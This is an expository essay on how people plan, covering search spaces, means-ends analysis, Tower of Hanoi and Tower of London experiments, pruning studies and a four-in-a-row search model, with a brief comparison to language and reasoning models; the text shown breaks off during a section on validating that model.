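# How People Plan: Memory, Habit and Limited Search, and What This Implies for Language Models

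## Planning as search, and why nobody can search everything

Planning is working out what to do before doing it. People plan when they fit four errands into a lunch hour or think about a chess move, and programmers have been writing software that plans since the 1950s. Psychologists and computer scientists describe planning in much the same terms, which are easiest to learn from a small example.

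A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of allowed actions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses the example of a parcel in Paris that has to reach London. The allowed actions are loading the parcel onto a truck, driving the truck between connected cities, and unloading the parcel. A valid plan is any sequence of allowed actions that reaches the goal, such as "load, drive to London, unload". A route with an unnecessary detour through Brussels would be longer but still valid.

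For Corrêa and his co-authors, who are computer scientists, planning means finding such a sequence. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review of the psychological research by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, defines it more narrowly, as mentally simulating the consequences of possible actions and picking the best action. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it does for a courier who has driven from Paris to London two hundred times and does it again without thinking. She has a valid plan but has simulated nothing, so she has planned only under the first definition. Much of the argument about language models depends on whether cases like hers count as planning.

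### Moving through a space of states

*Human Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1971) describes the standard picture of problem solving, in which a solver starts in one state and applies actions that lead to other states until one satisfies the goal. The state space is the set of all states the solver could reach. Simon and Newell wrote programs that solved puzzles and compared the programs' steps with those of people thinking aloud.

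*Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) describes a puzzle with a state space small enough to draw in full. Three men called Large, Medium and Small weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds, and they want to cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. A state records which bank each man is on and where the boat is. Cathy, the nine-year-old whose solution VanLehn analysed, seems to have kept track of nothing else. There are sixteen arrangements, but two can never occur because the boat would have had to cross empty, which leaves fourteen.

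The search tree is the branching set of futures formed by following each possible action with further possible actions. At the start there are four legal crossings, since any man can go alone and Medium can go with Small. Each crossing leads to a state with its own legal crossings. Five crossings deep, the tree already has 106 branches, and only two of them end with everybody across. In both, Medium and Small cross together, one of them brings the boat back, Large crosses alone, the other brings the boat back, and Medium and Small cross again. The tree has far more branches than the puzzle has states, of which there are fourteen, because it counts routes, and many routes pass through the same states.

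The difficulty of a search depends heavily on how the solver sets up the space. Simon and Newell give the example of organisers trying to pair 109 players in a knockout tennis tournament so as to need the fewest matches. Comparing possible draws would be a hopeless search, but it is unnecessary once the solver notices that every match eliminates exactly one player, so any draw takes 108 matches. Simon and Newell admitted that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" about how people find a good way of representing a problem. They had also tested their theory in detail on only three kinds of task (chess, proofs in logic and arithmetic puzzles), all much more clearly defined than most everyday planning.

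### Reducing the difference

A solver who cannot examine every route needs some way of choosing the next step. A heuristic is a low-effort rule for judging or choosing options that usually works but is not guaranteed to. In chess, for example, a player can judge a position by counting the pieces each side has left, with more points for the stronger ones. Hill climbing is a very simple heuristic for choosing actions, in which the solver takes whichever step makes the situation look more like the goal.

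Means-ends analysis adds subgoals to this. The solver looks for the largest difference between the present state and the goal, then for an action that would reduce it. If something blocks that action, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, a smaller problem that the solver attacks in the same way. A chain of sensible subgoals can lead to an action that doesn't resemble the original goal. Anderson's *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993) quotes an everyday example from Newell and Simon's 1972 book. A parent wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car reduces distance, but the car won't start. It needs a battery, and a repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the shop he needs one, so he looks for a telephone.

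The river puzzle shows how the two methods differ. Once Medium and Small have crossed, a hill climber is stuck, since every legal move takes somebody back to the wrong bank. A solver using means-ends analysis can continue, because Large still has to cross and needs the boat, so somebody must bring it back from the far side. The same method can also mislead. A solver who treats the heaviest man as the largest difference will send Large over first, and then only Large can bring the boat back. People do have trouble with moves like returning the boat. Anderson notes that they are very reluctant to take steps that lead temporarily away from the goal.

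How much of human thought works like this is less certain. Anderson wrote that means-ends analysis seems to be the premier human method, and he believed it to be innate in humans and other primates. Simon and Newell had already become more cautious. They had kept difference reduction at the centre of their theory for a decade from 1957, until data from a wider range of tasks persuaded them that it was a special case. Their broader claim, which is safer to rely on, was that people use whatever information a problem offers about where to look next, including how the present state compares with the goal.

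### What it would cost to check everything

Suppose a planner distrusts heuristics and decides to examine every possibility. With K options at each of N steps there are K^N sequences, because every option at one step can go with every option at the next. Take a visitor with a free Saturday in a strange city and five things she could do in each slot of the day. Kuperwajs and colleagues report brain recordings that put slow, step-by-step simulation, probably the kind people are conscious of, at about 800 milliseconds per imagined state. At that speed her planning would take this long:

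| Steps ahead | Sequences (5^N) | States to imagine | Time at 0.8 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 30 | 24 seconds |
| 4 | 625 | 780 | 10 minutes |
| 6 | 15,625 | 19,530 | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| 8 | 390,625 | 488,280 | 4.5 days |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 12,207,030 | 113 days |
| 12 | 244,140,625 | 305,175,780 | 7.7 years |

(The third column counts each point in the tree once, so that sequences with the same beginning share the work.)

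Thinking faster would help her only a little. The same review describes bursts of brain activity with as little as 40 milliseconds between steps, though it is an open question whether these do a different job in planning. If she could search at that rate, twenty times faster, she could look less than two steps further ahead, because each step multiplies the work by five. The table probably overstates how far she can search. From thinking-aloud records, Simon and Newell estimated that a solver visits only about ten states a minute. They also estimated that short-term memory holds around seven symbols, and that storing one more in long-term memory takes five to ten seconds. They wrote that a space of a few thousand states "might as well be infinite" for such a solver.

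Yet people solve problems with far larger search spaces. Simon and Newell studied a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The solver knows from the start that D is 5, which leaves nine letters, nine digits and 362,880 ways of matching them. Trying them all at five a minute would take about fifty days of nonstop work, but many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less.

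They manage it by working on whichever column has the fewest unknowns. In the rightmost column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries over. Further left, O plus E gives O, which can only happen if E is 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9. R, A, L and G follow by similar steps, without guessing. That leaves three letters and three digits, with six ways to assign them. The solvers whom Simon and Newell recorded filled in the digits in roughly this order, which is good evidence that they were using the structure of the sum rather than trying combinations.

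Games are harder to search, because an opponent makes half the moves. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied people playing four-in-a-row, a version of tic-tac-toe played on a four-by-nine board, where the first player to line up four pieces wins. A child can learn it in a minute, but it has about 1.2 × 10^16 positions in which the game is not yet over. Imagining every one of them for 0.8 seconds would take some 300 million years. For chess, Simon and Newell put the size of the search space at perhaps 10^120.

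Computers can't search everything either, though they can search further than people. Corrêa and his co-authors gave 360 hard planning tasks to three of the best classical planners, which are programs built to solve planning problems by search. Each planner used heuristics to guide its search and had half an hour per task. The strongest, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234.

### Ways out

So anyone who plans successfully avoids most of the search. The visitor with her free Saturday can do that in several ways. She can prune, which means dropping a branch of the tree without examining what lies beyond it. For example, she might rule out everything across the river. She can look only a little ahead, planning the morning and leaving the afternoon until lunch. If she has been to a similar city before, she can recall what she did there and adapt it. Or she can follow her routine for any Saturday away from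 home, which is to find a market and then have a long lunch.

All of these shortcuts can go wrong. The best afternoon may have been across the river, and the old plan may not suit the new city. Pruning and looking a short way ahead reduce search, while reusing an old plan or following a routine replaces it with memory. VanLehn describes a hypothesis that an expert who has met a type of problem many times recognises it and retrieves a solution, while a novice has to search for one. According to Anderson, Newell thought that routine activity and real problem solving differ only in the amount of search, and that people move from routine to problem solving as soon as something unfamiliar turns up. If that is right, the useful question about any human plan is how much of it came from search and how much from memory.

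### Language models and reasoning models

People now ask a similar question about machines. A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the connection strengths in a large artificial neural network until the predictions improve. To produce an answer, the program predicts a token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. No part of this procedure is explicitly about states, goals or actions, and any plan the program produces is more text.

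A reasoning model is a language model that, after further training, writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the typical training method. Developers give the model a problem, let it generate intermediate text and a final answer, and check the answer with a separate program. They then adjust the model so that text ending in correct answers becomes more likely. Because the checking program typically ignores the intermediate text, known as the reasoning trace, Kambhampati and colleagues warn against treating the trace as a record of thought. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that such systems have brought particular improvements in mathematics, coding and science. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether the extra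 training makes these models more than next-token predictors.

Newer models can produce valid plans. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, solved none of the 360 tasks that the classical planners failed about a third of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, eleven more than Scorpion Maidu. Researchers still disagree about how a model arrives at such a plan and whether that process counts as planning.

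Some critics argue that language models retrieve patterns from their training text and therefore do not plan (Kambhampati, 2024, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*). Others reply that people mostly retrieve too. The strength of that reply depends on the evidence about how people plan.

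## How people solve the Tower of Hanoi and the Tower of London as the puzzles grow

The Tower of Hanoi and the Tower of London help separate search from memory, because an experimenter can gradually lengthen the shortest solution and watch how people cope. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller toward the top. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The original version had eight disks, according to the mathematics magazine Plus, but psychologists mostly use three, four or five.

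The Tower of Hanoi has a small state space. Disks on the same peg must sit in order of size, so a state is just a list of which peg each disk is on. That gives 3^n states for n disks, or 81 for four disks and 243 for five. But the shortest solution gets long very quickly as disks are added.

### Why each extra disk doubles the work

Call the smallest possible number of moves for n disks M(n). The largest disk has to move at least once. When it does, nothing can be on top of it or on the peg it is going to, so the other n − 1 disks must all be stacked on the third peg. Getting them there takes at least M(n − 1) moves. Moving the largest disk takes one more, and bringing the other disks back on top of it takes at least another M(n − 1). A solver who does exactly this wastes no moves, so

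M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1.

The first few values are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, which fit the formula 2^n − 1. This holds for every n, because if M(n − 1) is 2^(n−1) − 1, then doubling it and adding one gives 2^n − 1.

The derivation also gives a method, called goal recursion, in which the solver moves a tower by first moving the smaller tower above its largest disk in the same way. For example, in a three-disk puzzle, disks 1 (the smallest) to 3 must go from peg A to peg C. Disk 3 must go to C, but 2 is on top of it, so 2 must go to B. Disk 1 is on top of 2, so 1 must go to C, which it can do immediately. The table shows the goals the solver must remember before each move, where 3→C means "get disk 3 to peg C".

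| Move | Goals in mind, oldest first | Disk moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3→C, 2→B, 1→C | 1 to C |
| 2 | 3→C, 2→B | 2 to B |
| 3 | 3→C, 1→B | 1 to B |
| 4 | 3→C | 3 to C |
| 5 | 2→C, 1→A | 1 to A |
| 6 | 2→C | 2 to C |
| 7 | 1→C | 1 to C |

Computer scientists call a list like this a stack, since the solver adds new goals on top and always deals with the top one first. The stack for n disks starts with n goals, which for four disks are 4→C, 3→B, 2→C and 1→B. The destinations alternate, so the smallest disk should first move to the goal peg when the number of disks is odd and to the other empty peg when it is even. Someone who always starts by moving it to the goal peg will therefore get the first move of a four-disk puzzle wrong.

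### Simon's strategies and what they ask of memory

In 1975 Herbert Simon showed that people could reach the same shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi in quite different ways. Goldwater (2010), in *Models of Problem Solving*, sorts Simon's strategies into breaking the problem into subproblems, two simpler strategies that respond to how the disks look at each moment, and learning by rote.

Goal recursion is the first of these. Welsh and Huizinga (2005) explain in *Tower of Hanoi disk-transfer task* that a solver using it doesn't need to look at the disks, as long as she knows where she is in the stack of goals; but she does have to remember the stack.

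With a perceptual strategy, the solver looks at the pegs after every move, finds the largest disk not yet in place, and tries to clear its path. This takes less memory because the pegs show how far she has got. But she has no rule for where to put the smaller disks in the meantime, so she often has to guess between two legal moves.

Memorised moves take the least thought. A solver can learn the seven moves in the table as a list, though the list won't work for a taller tower, or she can notice a pattern in them. Disk 1 moves on every odd turn and always goes round the pegs in the same direction, from A to C to B to A to C. On even turns, she makes the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. This pattern works for a tower of any height (with the direction reversed if the number of disks is even), and she only has to remember which way disk 1 goes round and whether it has just moved.

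All of these can produce the same valid plan, so a perfect solution doesn't reveal how much planning went into it.

### Most people don't start with the good method

Ruiz and Newell (1989), in *Tower-noticing triggers strategy-change in the Tower of Hanoi*, analysed the words and moves of three people who thought aloud while solving the five-disk puzzle. All three began with guided trial and error. They avoided moving the same disk twice in a row or putting a disk back where it had just come from, but otherwise they mostly took whatever move looked reasonable. Two later switched to goal recursion, each within a single move. Both had been paying attention to the small towers that form along the way, and one had set herself practice puzzles with one, two, three and four disks. The third solved the puzzle without finding the recursive method and looked ahead only six times.

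Three people are too few to show how common this is. Welsh and Huizinga gave 81 students 60 four-disk problems each, with solutions of six to fifteen moves, and then asked them how to solve the full fifteen-move version. About 80% said that the largest disk has to reach its peg first, and about as many said that the smaller disks have to be moved out of its way. Only 45% said where the smaller disks should go, which is into a tower on the spare peg, and only 32% described the whole method.

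The students who mentioned the spare-peg tower did better, but this explained only 17% of the variation in scores. Once Welsh and Huizinga accounted for this, no other part of the method improved the prediction. They also describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, in which students who learned a form of the recursive strategy beforehand could explain it better but did no better on the puzzle than students who had been given time to explore it. So people can get quite good at the puzzle without being able to say how it works.

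Practice also speeds up people's moves sooner than it reduces the number of moves they need. In *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase*, Lowenscuss-Erlich, Karni and colleagues (2024) had students solve the same four-disk puzzle 18 times in a row. The time per move stopped falling consistently after about three attempts, but the number of moves kept falling slowly throughout the session.

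### Solving it on a screen and in the head

*The Effect of Mode of Presentation on Tower of Hanoi Problem Solving*, by Fansher, Shah and Hélie, tested how much it helps to see the disks move. In the first experiment, 138 students who did not know the puzzle had 15 minutes to solve it with four disks, then 15 minutes to solve it with five. In the computer version, the disks moved on the screen. In the mental version, students had only a printed picture that never changed, and they called out moves to an experimenter on the other side of a divider. They could ask to see the current position, but the experimenter told them to do so as little as possible. A second experiment repeated the comparison online with 371 people, who typed their moves in both versions.

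| Share who finished in 15 minutes | On screen | In the head |
|---|---|---|
| Four disks, students | 100% | 91% |
| Five disks, students | 93% | 63% |
| Four disks, online | 96% | 88% |
| Five disks, online | 87% | 55% |

One extra disk made little difference to people who could see the puzzle but a large difference to people who couldn't. The online participants who did the five-disk puzzle mentally still looked at the current position 13 to 16 times on average, so they weren't working entirely in their heads.

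People who finished the five-disk puzzle in their heads took about 14 fewer moves in both experiments, according to the regression estimates. With four disks there was no reliable difference, and the online groups took about 31 or 32 moves, roughly twice the minimum of 15. People working in their heads were also much slower. In the online experiment, they took 14.0 seconds per move on the five-disk puzzle, compared with 5.2 seconds for people using the screen.

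The students' own accounts are consistent with this. Those who had tried both versions said they relied more on subgoals and remembered move sequences when solving the puzzle in their heads, and more on trial and error when using the screen. Fansher and colleagues treat remembered sequences as similar to goal recursion, which is generous because someone could remember a sequence without understanding it. They also gave the students only the names of the strategies, without definitions.

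The move counts may also be misleading, because they cover only people who finished. Fewer people finished when they solved the puzzle in their heads, so perhaps only the best solvers were left. Fansher and colleagues reply that most of the people who ran out of time had made about the minimum number of moves or fewer, so they were not moving disks at random. If so, many people failed at five disks because they were too slow. At 14 seconds a move, 15 minutes allows only about 64 moves, barely twice the minimum.

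It seems plausible that people plan more when acting without a plan takes a lot of time or effort. Morgan and Patrick, in *Paying the price works*, tested a related idea by making the goal position harder to view. People solved the four-disk puzzle more efficiently in the hardest condition, where they had to move the mouse and wait two and a half seconds to see the goal.

### Where people go wrong

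Welsh, Cicerello and colleagues (1995), in *Error and Temporal Patterns in Tower of Hanoi Performance*, found that 37 adults solving the fifteen-move puzzle made most of their errors at moves 1, 5 and 9. At each of these moves, the solver has to start shifting a tower of two or more disks. Move 1 starts clearing the smaller disks off the largest one. Move 5 comes just after disk 3 has reached the spare peg, when disks 1 and 2 have to follow it. Move 9 comes just after the largest disk has reached its goal, when the other three disks have to follow it. The best solvers slowed down more than the others before these moves, especially before the ninth.

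At most points, a solver can choose the next move using simple habits, such as not undoing the last move and putting disk 1 on top of disk 2 whenever disk 2 has just moved. At the start of a new tower, these habits are not enough, and she needs a goal, which she must either remember or work out again.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, built a computer model of that remembering. Many earlier models had given the solver a perfect stack, from which the right goal always came back at the right time. This is hard to believe of human memory, since a goal may have to survive five or ten seconds of thinking about other disks. Altmann and Trafton instead treated goals as ordinary memories that fade. The strength, or activation, of a goal is

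m = ln(n / √T),

where n is the number of times the solver has brought the goal to mind and T is the time since she formed it. Suppose she rehearses a goal ten times in the first second. Its activation is then ln(10/1), or about 2.3. If she doesn't think of it for the next nine seconds, it falls to ln(10/√10), or about 1.15, and any goal she has rehearsed more recently will come to mind first. To get the old goal back she needs a reminder. In the model, the reminder is the disk itself, which the previous move has often just uncovered. This may be part of why the puzzle is so much harder in the head, where there is no uncovered disk to see.

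Altmann and Trafton compared the model with data that Anderson and his colleagues had collected from people they had steered towards goal recursion. On perfect four-disk solutions, these people paused for 9.7 seconds before move 1, 6.6 seconds before move 9 and 5.4 seconds before move 13, but only about two seconds before every even-numbered move. The model reproduced the pauses by spending one or two seconds strengthening each new goal. Its errors came from retrieving the wrong goal. With no further adjustment, it took an average of 17.7 moves for four disks and 50.6 for five, while the people had taken 19.2 and 53.5. Even though they had been pointed to the right method, people exceeded the minimum of 15 moves by 28% with four disks and the minimum of 31 by 73% with five.

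The close match supports the idea that people lose track of goals, but it doesn't show how they do. Anderson and Douglass had proposed a rival model in 2001 that also didn't assume a perfect goal stack. In their model, each subgoal is linked to the goal it serves, and errors happen because the right goal has faded too far to retrieve, never because a wrong goal is retrieved instead.

The pauses also suggest that people plan only part of the solution before they touch a disk. In the five-disk puzzle, they waited 14.9 seconds before the first move and another 9 seconds at move 17, just after the largest disk had reached its peg. On Altmann and Trafton's account, people use the first pause to work out the few goals needed to free the largest disk, and plan the rest only after that disk has moved. Welsh and Huizinga cite similar evidence from a retold version of the puzzle, where people explored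 for a long time, then went quickly to the goal, and did not seem to have the whole solution in mind at the start.

### The Tower of London

The Tower of London is a smaller puzzle, which Shallice introduced in 1982 to test planning in patients with frontal lobe damage. It has three balls of different colours and three pegs, which hold up to three, two and one balls. The solver moves one ball at a time to copy a target arrangement, and any ball can sit on any other. There are only 36 arrangements, and none is more than eight moves from any other. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, it has no single procedure that solves every case.

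Fimbel, Lauzon and Rainville (2009), in *Performance of Humans vs. Exploration Algorithms on the Tower of London Test*, used the Tower of London to ask whether people search as computers do. Because computers are far faster than people, the researchers compared how quickly solution times grow as the tasks get longer. A search program that can store every position it has visited does 56 units of work on an average five-move task and 90 on an eight-move task. A program that can store only its current route keeps revisiting the same positions, and its work roughly triples with each extra move, from 311 units at five moves to about 10,000 at eight.

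Thirty-five older people solved tasks of one to five moves, and thirty young adults solved tasks of two to eight. For tasks of up to five moves, an exponential curve fitted both groups' times better than a straight line. In each group, the times for different tasks also had a correlation of 0.92 with the amount of work the memory-limited program did. Fimbel and colleagues concluded that beginners search systematically.

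That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence. The memory-limited program's average work triples with each added move, and this matched people's times less well than the nearly linear growth in work of the program with unlimited memory. People's times probably grew exponentially, but more slowly than the memory-limited program's work. As Fimbel and colleagues warn, a similar growth curve doesn't show that people were examining positions the way a program does.

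The young adults' times hardly changed between five-move and eight-move tasks, although the memory-limited program's work grew about thirtyfold. They reached the target without breaking a rule in 597 of 600 attempts, so they weren't giving up. Fimbel and colleagues think that practice had replaced much of the search. They had seen people discover small routines, such as a four-move way of swapping two balls on one peg, and then quickly recognise other places to use them. A solver with a few such routines only has to decide which ones to string together. Consistent with this, the time before the first move still rose on the harder tasks, while the time spent moving fell slightly.

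Faster hand movements cannot explain much of this. Twenty simple ball movements took 24.8 seconds before the test and 19.8 seconds after it, while the number of moves needed rose from five to eight. But the tasks always came in order from shortest to longest, so everyone who reached an eight-move task had already solved thirty others. Without a group that started with the long tasks, we can't tell how long a beginner would take to solve them. The times also include solutions that used more moves than necessary, so some people may have saved time by planning less carefully. Memory replacing search is a good explanation of the flat curve, but Fimbel and colleagues did not observe this directly, because they did not record which routines people used in this experiment.

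### Beyond five disks

There is little evidence on how people solve the Tower of Hanoi with many disks. A standard computerised test that Borchert describes in *Tower of Hanoi* goes up to five disks, and so do the experiments above. Controlled studies of untrained adults with seven or more disks are hard to find, if there are any. A claim that ordinary people fail at eight disks therefore rests on extrapolation and anecdote.

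The extrapolation is easy to get wrong because a person can fail in two ways. She may never find a method, or she may know one but slip while carrying it out. The table assumes a solver who knows a perfect method, moves at the 5.2 seconds per move that Fansher and colleagues measured on the screen, and slips once in every hundred moves, a rate invented for illustration.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Time needed | Chance of no slip |
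|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 1.3 minutes | 86% |
| 5 | 31 | 2.7 minutes | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 11 minutes | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 22 minutes | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1.5 hours | 0.003% |

This solver understands the ten-disk puzzle as well as the four-disk one. At eight disks, she would fail every time under a 15-minute limit, and even with unlimited time she would almost never solve the puzzle without a mistake.

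If she makes a mistake with real disks in front of her, she can see it and carry on from there, because goal recursion works from any legal arrangement. Eight disks require a stack of eight goals, more than the seven or so symbols that Simon and Newell thought short-term memory could hold, but she doesn't have to remember them all. She can work the goals out again by looking at the pegs, or follow the pattern of disk 1, which doesn't require them. If she had to recite all 255 moves with nothing to look at, she would lose most of that help, and the experiments in which people tried to solve the five-disk puzzle in their heads suggest that many people would get lost long before the end.

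## Cutting the search short: pruning and limited depth

Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that nobody can observe planning directly. Someone who pauses before moving a disk in the Tower of Hanoi is probably planning, but the pause doesn't show which sequences of moves she considered or which she dropped. Researchers therefore mostly infer how people plan from the choices they make. They write several programs that search in different ways and test which program's choices are most like a person's.

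Each program, or model, assigns a probability to every option in a situation. Its parameters are adjustable numbers, such as the chance of giving up at each step. Researchers find the parameter values that make the person's actual choices most probable, then compare models. Suppose one model gave each of her choices a probability of 0.8 and another gave each 0.6. One choice would be weak evidence for the first model, but over twenty choices it makes her behaviour (0.8/0.6)^20, or about 315, times more probable than the second does. A model with more parameters can fit better just by matching accidents in the data, so researchers penalise extra parameters or test the model on choices they left out of the fitting.

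### Stopping at a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, used this method to study pruning. Their 46 volunteers saw six boxes on a screen. Two keys led from each box to two others, always the same two, and the volunteers practised until they could reliably find their way around. After that, each move won 140 or 20 pence, or lost either 20 pence or a larger sum (70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the volunteer's group). In each round, a volunteer started in a random box and had to earn as much as possible over two to eight moves, which meant there were between 4 and 256 possible sequences.

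Suppose a volunteer in the 70-pence group starts in box 3 with three moves to make. On the route through boxes 6, 1 and 2, she loses 70 pence, then another 20, and then wins 140, for a total gain of 50 pence. The best route without a large loss goes through boxes 4 and 2 and back to 3, for a total loss of 20 pence. If she stops thinking about the first route when she sees the 70-pence loss, she never finds the 140 pence behind it and ends up 70 pence worse off. The same shortcut costs 40 pence in the 100-pence group and nothing in the 140-pence group, where both routes lead to a total loss of 20 pence.

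In the models, the value of a move is

Q = r + (1 − γ) × Q′,

where r is the immediate gain or loss, Q′ is the value of the best move from the next box, and γ is the probability of stopping there. A planner who stops counts everything further on as zero. Huys and his co-authors compared a model that never stops, a model with the same γ everywhere, and a model with one γ after large losses and another after all other moves. The table applies the three models to the example, with stopping probabilities invented for illustration.

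| Planner | Route through the 70-pence loss | Route around it |
|---|---|---|
| Never stops | +50 | −20 |
| Stops 20% of the time everywhere | +4 | −9 to −23 |
| Stops 60% of the time after a large loss, 20% elsewhere | −33 | −9 to −23 |

(The last column gives a range because the value depends on the order of the small gains and losses.)

Only the third planner chooses the worse route. This kind of model best fit the volunteers' choices. The model that never stops gave the higher value to the key they pressed 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, which had two stopping probabilities and one other addition, did so 91% of the time. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere.

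If people weighed the cost of pruning, they should have pruned less in the 70-pence group, where it cost the most. Huys and colleagues found no such difference and concluded that pruning is a reflex. They compare it to pigeons that keep pecking at a light that predicts food, even when every peck cancels the food. However, each group had only 15 or 16 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

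The reflex was also far from absolute. Volunteers in the 70-pence group were willing to take the loss when they had only the example's three moves to make, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came deeper in a five-move tree. The best model can produce this pattern with fixed stopping probabilities, though Huys and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the task's particular gains and losses. A planner who prunes more when there is more to work out would behave in much the same way.

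A dislike of losses did not fully explain the volunteers' choices. Someone who considers a loss of 100 pence followed by a gain of 140 might reject the sequence because the loss feels like 240. To account for this, the researchers fitted models that could give each gain and loss its own weight. People treated the large loss as about 1.4 times as important as an equal gain, but the models could explain their choices only if they also included extra stopping after large losses.

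The best model also included the influence of memory. Even in a task built to require search, people partly chose places that had paid off before. For example, moving from box 6 to box 1 cost 20 pence, but the next move could then win 140. With at least two moves left, people sensibly went to box 1 about 90% of the time. With one move left, they could no longer collect the 140 pence, and going to box 3 would have won them 20, but they still went to box 1 about 40% of the time.

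### Splitting a sequence and keeping the pieces

A planner can also save effort by dividing a long sequence of choices into parts and searching each part separately. A full search of eight two-way choices covers 256 sequences, while two searches of four choices cover 16 each, or 32 in all. But the best first half may leave the planner in a bad position to start the second.

Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015), in *Interplay of Approximate Planning Strategies*, found that people divided a moderately long planning task in this way, and that their choice of subgoals saved nearly as much computation as any division could. Within each part, people searched some way ahead and then took whatever step looked best. They also kept pruning at large losses, even when this left them worse off.

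People came to favour particular sequences of moves for reaching their subgoals, and these sequences differed from person to person. *Heuristics of Control* (Dayan, 2015) describes this as storing action sequences found by search and reproducing them directly, which is called memoization. *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time* (Daniel and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with the London Underground. Someone who works near Tottenham Court Road can use her remembered route there as the first part of a trip to the cinema, while someone who is more often at Victoria might be tempted to take the Circle line instead.

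This makes it harder to sort plans into searched and remembered ones. The commuter found her way to work by searching, perhaps years ago, and now remembers the whole route. To plan her trip to the cinema, she may need only a short search for the last part.

### Ignoring what probably won't happen

In the tasks so far, the result of every action was certain. When results are uncertain, the search tree grows faster, because a planner has to consider each possible result of each action. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (Sass, Gönner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people save effort by ignoring unlikely results. Players steered a spaceship among six planets and gained or lost fuel at each one. The researchers excluded ten people who did worse than chance and analysed the choices of 57 adults aged 18 to 35 and 50 aged 65 to 75.

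The players had three steps per round. At each step they could move to the next planet or jump to a more distant one. Moves always worked. In calm conditions, a jump reached its target 90% of the time and landed on each of the target's two neighbours 5% of the time. In rough conditions, these figures were 50% and 25%. Moving has one possible result and jumping has three, so each step has four possible outcomes and a full three-step search covers 4^3 = 64 branches. A player who assumes that every jump will reach its target has only 2^3 = 8 to consider.

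In simulations, this shortcut did not worsen play in calm conditions. In rough conditions, a player who used it still got 89% of the way from random play to the best possible play. In both age groups, models that ignored the unlikely landings explained people's choices better than models that considered every landing. So people can prune in a way that suits the task well, even if they also prune at large losses when they shouldn't. The shortcut is safe here partly because a missed jump can only lose the player some fuel, and it could do serious harm in a task where the unlikely result was a disaster.

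The players still took into account that jumps could miss. The best-fitting model, though only slightly better than pruning alone, combined pruning with a discount on the value of any jump. With this discount, an even chance of 100 points counted for about 6 points to the average older adult and about 25 to the average younger adult. If this model is right, people treated jumping as risky in general without working out where a miss would leave them.

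They also didn't look all three steps ahead. The estimated planning depth, or number of steps considered before the first action, averaged about 2.2 for the younger adults and 1.5 for the older ones. Both groups spent around eight seconds on the first decision, so rushing doesn't explain why the older adults planned less. But the models fitted the older adults less well, and Sass and colleagues note that this group may have been using a strategy that none of the four models included.

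### A model of search in four-in-a-row

A three-step task cannot show anyone planning five steps ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues wanted a task that allowed deeper planning, so they used four-in-a-row on a board of 36 squares. The two main parts of their model are a quick way of judging a position and a way of deciding which positions to imagine next.

The judgement is a weighted count of patterns on the board. When it is the player's turn in an imagined position, its value to her is

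V = w₀ × centre + C × Σ wᵢ × (her patterns of type i) − Σ wᵢ × (her opponent's patterns of type i) + noise.

The patterns are two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. The first three count only if there is still room to complete the line. The centre term measures whose pieces are closer to the middle. The weights w set how much each pattern matters to this player. C adjusts for whose turn it is, since three in a row wins immediately for the player about to move, while her opponent's three can still be blocked. The noise makes the judgement slightly unreliable, as a person's would be.

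The model improves on this first impression by best-first search, which means always extending the line of play that currently looks best. Suppose it is Black's turn and she has two candidate moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8 to her at first glance. The model extends the first by considering three of White's replies, which lead to positions worth 5.2, 4.8 and 0.3 to Black. White will presumably choose the reply that is worst for Black, so the value of her first move drops from 2.3 to 0.3. The second move, at 1.8, now looks better, so the model extends it next.

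The rule for passing values back up the tree is called minimax. On Black's turns, a position takes the highest value among the positions it leads to, and on White's turns it takes the lowest. After each extension, the model prunes any move that looks worse than the best one by more than a certain margin. It then stops with a fixed probability, and otherwise continues.

Finally, the model includes lapses. It randomly leaves out some of the patterns on the board before each search, and it occasionally makes a completely random move. If it never left out patterns, it could not explain why people sometimes fail to complete an obvious line of four.

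### Checking the model against eyes and clocks

The model by van Opheusden and colleagues has ten adjustable parameters, which give it plenty of freedom to fit the data, so they tested it in several ways. In games between 40 people, it predicted the exact square a person chose on 41% of the moves left out of the fitting. Removing the search, the patterns or the lapses made its predictions worse. Thirty observers who knew the game watched short clips and could tell people's moves from the model's 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

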